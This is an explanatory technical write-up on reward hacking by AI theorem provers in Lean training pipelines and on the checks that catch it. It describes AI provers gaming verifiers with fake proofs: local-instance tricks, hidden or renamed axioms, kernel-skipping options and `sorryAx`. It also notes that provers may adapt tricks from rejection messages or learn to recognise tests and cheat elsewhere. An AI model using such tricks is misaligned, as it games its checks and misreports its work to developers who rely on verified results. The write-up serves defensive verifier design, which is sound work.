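A compile check and a text match together miss nine of the ten tricks and may also miss the tenth, the unsafe declaration. A pipeline like LongCat's original one therefore offers almost no protection against a prover that can edit the context. Even with an axiom audit and a kernel replay added, the checks still miss shadowed names, added variables, notation, local instances and unsafe declarations. A statement comparison, an axiom audit and a kernel replay together catch all ten, provided they run outside the submitted file. SafeVerify and Comparator both use all three.

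If the pipeline writes the context, as in *VeriSoftBench*, the prover can't use most of these tricks, and the compile check is much stronger than it appears in the table.

### Three tricks that need different checks

Rute's fake addition, which uses a local instance, passes the compile check, text match, axiom audit and kernel replay, so a pipeline could run all four and still give the full reward for a false claim. Only the statement comparison reliably catches the trick. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* argues that kernel-level audits are necessary, but adds that its own audit doesn't independently validate what a theorem means, so such an audit misses tricks like the fake addition.

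A proof that uses the hidden axiom `hello_world` passes both the statement comparison and the replay, so the pipeline has to rely on the axiom audit, whose result depends on which axioms it permits. Developers who want to allow `native_decide` have to permit the axioms it adds, one for each computation in recent versions of Lean. Axiom's *verify proof* documentation suggests permitting them with a name pattern, but warns that an adversary could give a malicious axiom a matching name. A prover that learned the pattern could rename `hello_world` to fit it. Rejecting `native_decide` is safer for untrusted files.

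LongCat's search through a tree of lemmas raises a similar problem, because it gives the model proved lemmas as axioms. An audit during the search would have to permit exactly those axioms. Restoring the real proofs and auditing the assembled file is simpler.

Detecting the kernel-skipping option requires a replay, because the option shows up in neither the statement nor the axiom list. *FrontierMath Erdős* lists three ways to bypass the kernel at compile time: this option, code that adds declarations directly, and a faulty tactic. Replay works against all three because it rechecks the stored proof, regardless of how it was added.

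A syntax-tree check could look for the option, but it can't ban every `set_option` line, because the standard header in both Leanabell papers contains `set_option maxHeartbeats 0`, which only removes a resource limit. The check needs a list of permitted or forbidden options. None of LongCat's nine patterns involves options, so the repaired reward may still accept this trick.

### A fast check first, then a strict one

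In GasStationManager's discussion, Rute proposed using a fast checker inside the training loop and a more rigorous one for benchmark results. He also suggested running the rigorous checker periodically during training to find bugs in the fast one. A stricter version of this idea applies the fast check to every attempt and sends every attempt that passes to the strict check before giving any reward. The average cost of an attempt is then:

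cost of the fast check + share that passes × cost of the strict check

At the speeds Xin and colleagues measured for the AXLE paper, SafeVerify would take about 21 hours on their machine to check the 8,192 attempts in one round of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's training, and Comparator would take about 88. If `verify_proof` ran first and a tenth of the attempts passed, the totals would fall to about 7 and 14 hours. These rough estimates may be too low because most of the measured requests were rejected, and files that pass may take longer to check.

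At these speeds, checking in two stages saves time only while fewer than about 75% of attempts pass the first stage for SafeVerify, or 94% for Comparator. If 98% passed, as in the hacking LongCat model, the two stages would take about 26 hours with SafeVerify and 91 with Comparator, longer than the strict check alone. The strict check would also have the most work when cheating spread, so a pipeline that skipped strict checks when the queue grew would lose its protection when it was most needed. It should delay the reward instead.

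Even the fast check takes a lot of computing power for smaller teams. *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (2026) compares two servers on 10,000 proofs, using 64 Lean workers. Kimina Lean Server averaged 0.164 seconds per proof and the team's own pipeline averaged 0.179. These appear to be total times divided by the number of proofs. If so, the Kimina server took about 27 minutes for the whole set, and each proof occupied a worker for roughly ten seconds. The team could not readily get more than 64 workers, whereas Kimina-Prover Preview's developers report using 640 processor cores for verification during reinforcement learning.

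The team trains a model to evaluate proofs on graphics processors, which speeds up training when CPU cores are scarce. Such a model could reasonably help choose which attempts to send to Lean. Using it alone to assign rewards would be risky, because a prover could learn to write incorrect proofs that the model accepts.

In two-stage checking, the strict stage should start from the source text and not from files compiled in the first stage, since the prover's code may have run during the first stage. Both stages should use the same version of Lean. In one version of Axiom's online service, Comparator supported only Lean 4.21.0 and ignored the version the user had requested, according to the service's *Comparator* page. A proof written for another version could therefore fail for reasons unrelated to cheating. The strict stage can save time by running quick tests first. LeanParanoia has an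 option to stop at the first failed check, according to its page on Reservoir, Lean's package index.

Periodic checks take less compute but can miss rare tricks. If a pipeline applies the strict check to a random 1% of the files that pass, and 100 of those files are fakes, the sample has about a 37% chance of containing none of them. With 300 fakes, the chance is about 5%. Sampling would quickly expose a prover that produces fakes as often as LongCat's did, but it might take several rounds to expose one that produces them as rarely as DeepSeek's. Every fake in the meantime would earn a reward.

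The strict check is fast enough to run on final results, even for large projects. *A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research* (2026) describes running Comparator on ten theorems from a project with 22 files and 7,384 lines of Lean, and reports that the kernel in the sandbox accepted the project in 155 seconds.

### What a prover learns from a rejection

If a pipeline gives a detected fake a reward of 0, the same as an ordinary failure, training may not discourage the fake. Suppose 31 of 32 attempts at a theorem fail and the other is a fake that the strict check rejects. All 32 rewards are then 0, so no attempt has an advantage over the others. The check removes the advantage of +5.6 that the fake would otherwise have had, but it doesn't make the prover less likely to try the fake again. Ji and colleagues' training method leaves out groups in which every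 attempt passes or every attempt fails, so it would ignore this group.

If the fake got a reward of −1 while ordinary failures got 0, its advantage would be about −5.6, and the method would strongly discourage it. But the strict check also rejects some correct proofs. SafeVerify, for example, rejects some because of how Lean names private helpers, so a penalty of −1 would push the prover away from correct proofs that use such helpers. A pipeline could reserve the penalty for clear violations, such as a false axiom or a changed definition, and give 0 when the cause is uncertain.

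Training pipelines must also decide how much of the verifier's feedback to show the prover. Error messages help provers repair ordinary mistakes. Ji and colleagues included them in the prompt for the next attempt. Their method raised the MiniF2F scores of its two starting models by 3.2 and 2.0 percentage points with 128 attempts, although other parts of the training may have contributed. They also tried a more detailed reward based on the verifier's feedback, but it didn't produce good results.

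A prover can also use the strict check's explanation to adapt its trick. If the message identifies `local instance` as the problem, the prover's next attempt could use `attribute [instance]`. This matters most for syntax-tree checks and blocklists, which may miss another spelling of the same trick. A message that the compiled statement differs from the trusted one helps a cheating prover less, because a different statement won't match however it is spelled.

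It isn't clear how much feedback the LongCat prover gets about its rejected proofs. According to the team's description of the training data, the feedback includes the result of the syntax-tree check. But the prompt for ordinary proofs offers only a Lean compiler as a tool, and another prompt mentions a tool that returns the status "Valid" without explaining what that status covers.

Hiding why a proof was rejected doesn't prevent cheating. The search in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* never showed compiler messages to the model, and DeepSeek's prover still produced proofs that depended on `sorryAx`. That model had already been trained, so the result is only weak evidence of how hiding the messages affects training. But a reward without an explanation still reinforces any trick that passes. A sensible compromise is to return ordinary compiler errors, give only a pass or fail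 from the strict check, and state the general rules in the prompt. The prompt would forbid `native_decide`, for instance, but the feedback wouldn't explain why each fake failed.

GasStationManager expected proof checkers to have occasional bugs and wanted training to reveal them. He suggested, among other things, adding theorems known to be false to the training problems. If the prover "proves" one, the checker must have a gap. A pipeline can also include both a theorem and its negation, even if nobody knows which is true, because a prover that "proves" both has also exposed a gap.

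Testing a prover on false theorems is a good way to find tricks that work on almost anything, such as `#exit`, but it is less likely to reveal a fake that depends on a particular definition. Rute thought that a language model might not try to prove an obviously false statement, so the false theorems would have to look plausible. GasStationManager worried that if developers discarded every model that failed this test, they could select models that recognise the test and cheat elsewhere. They would reduce that risk by using the false theorems to find and repair the gap in their checks, then checking earlier successes again.

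He also proposed training a second model to judge proofs without access to Lean and rewarding it for reporting its true confidence. In May 2025 he tried a simple version with OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Both identified the unfinished `apply?` step in DeepSeek's MiniF2F proof, but both rejected a valid proof that exactly 11 numbers below 1,000 have three divisors because they couldn't interpret its tactics. Those models are now old, and he found that they generally interpreted the other proofs he tried correctly. Even so, such a judge is better suited to choosing files for closer inspection than to deciding the reward, since a prover can learn to persuade it.
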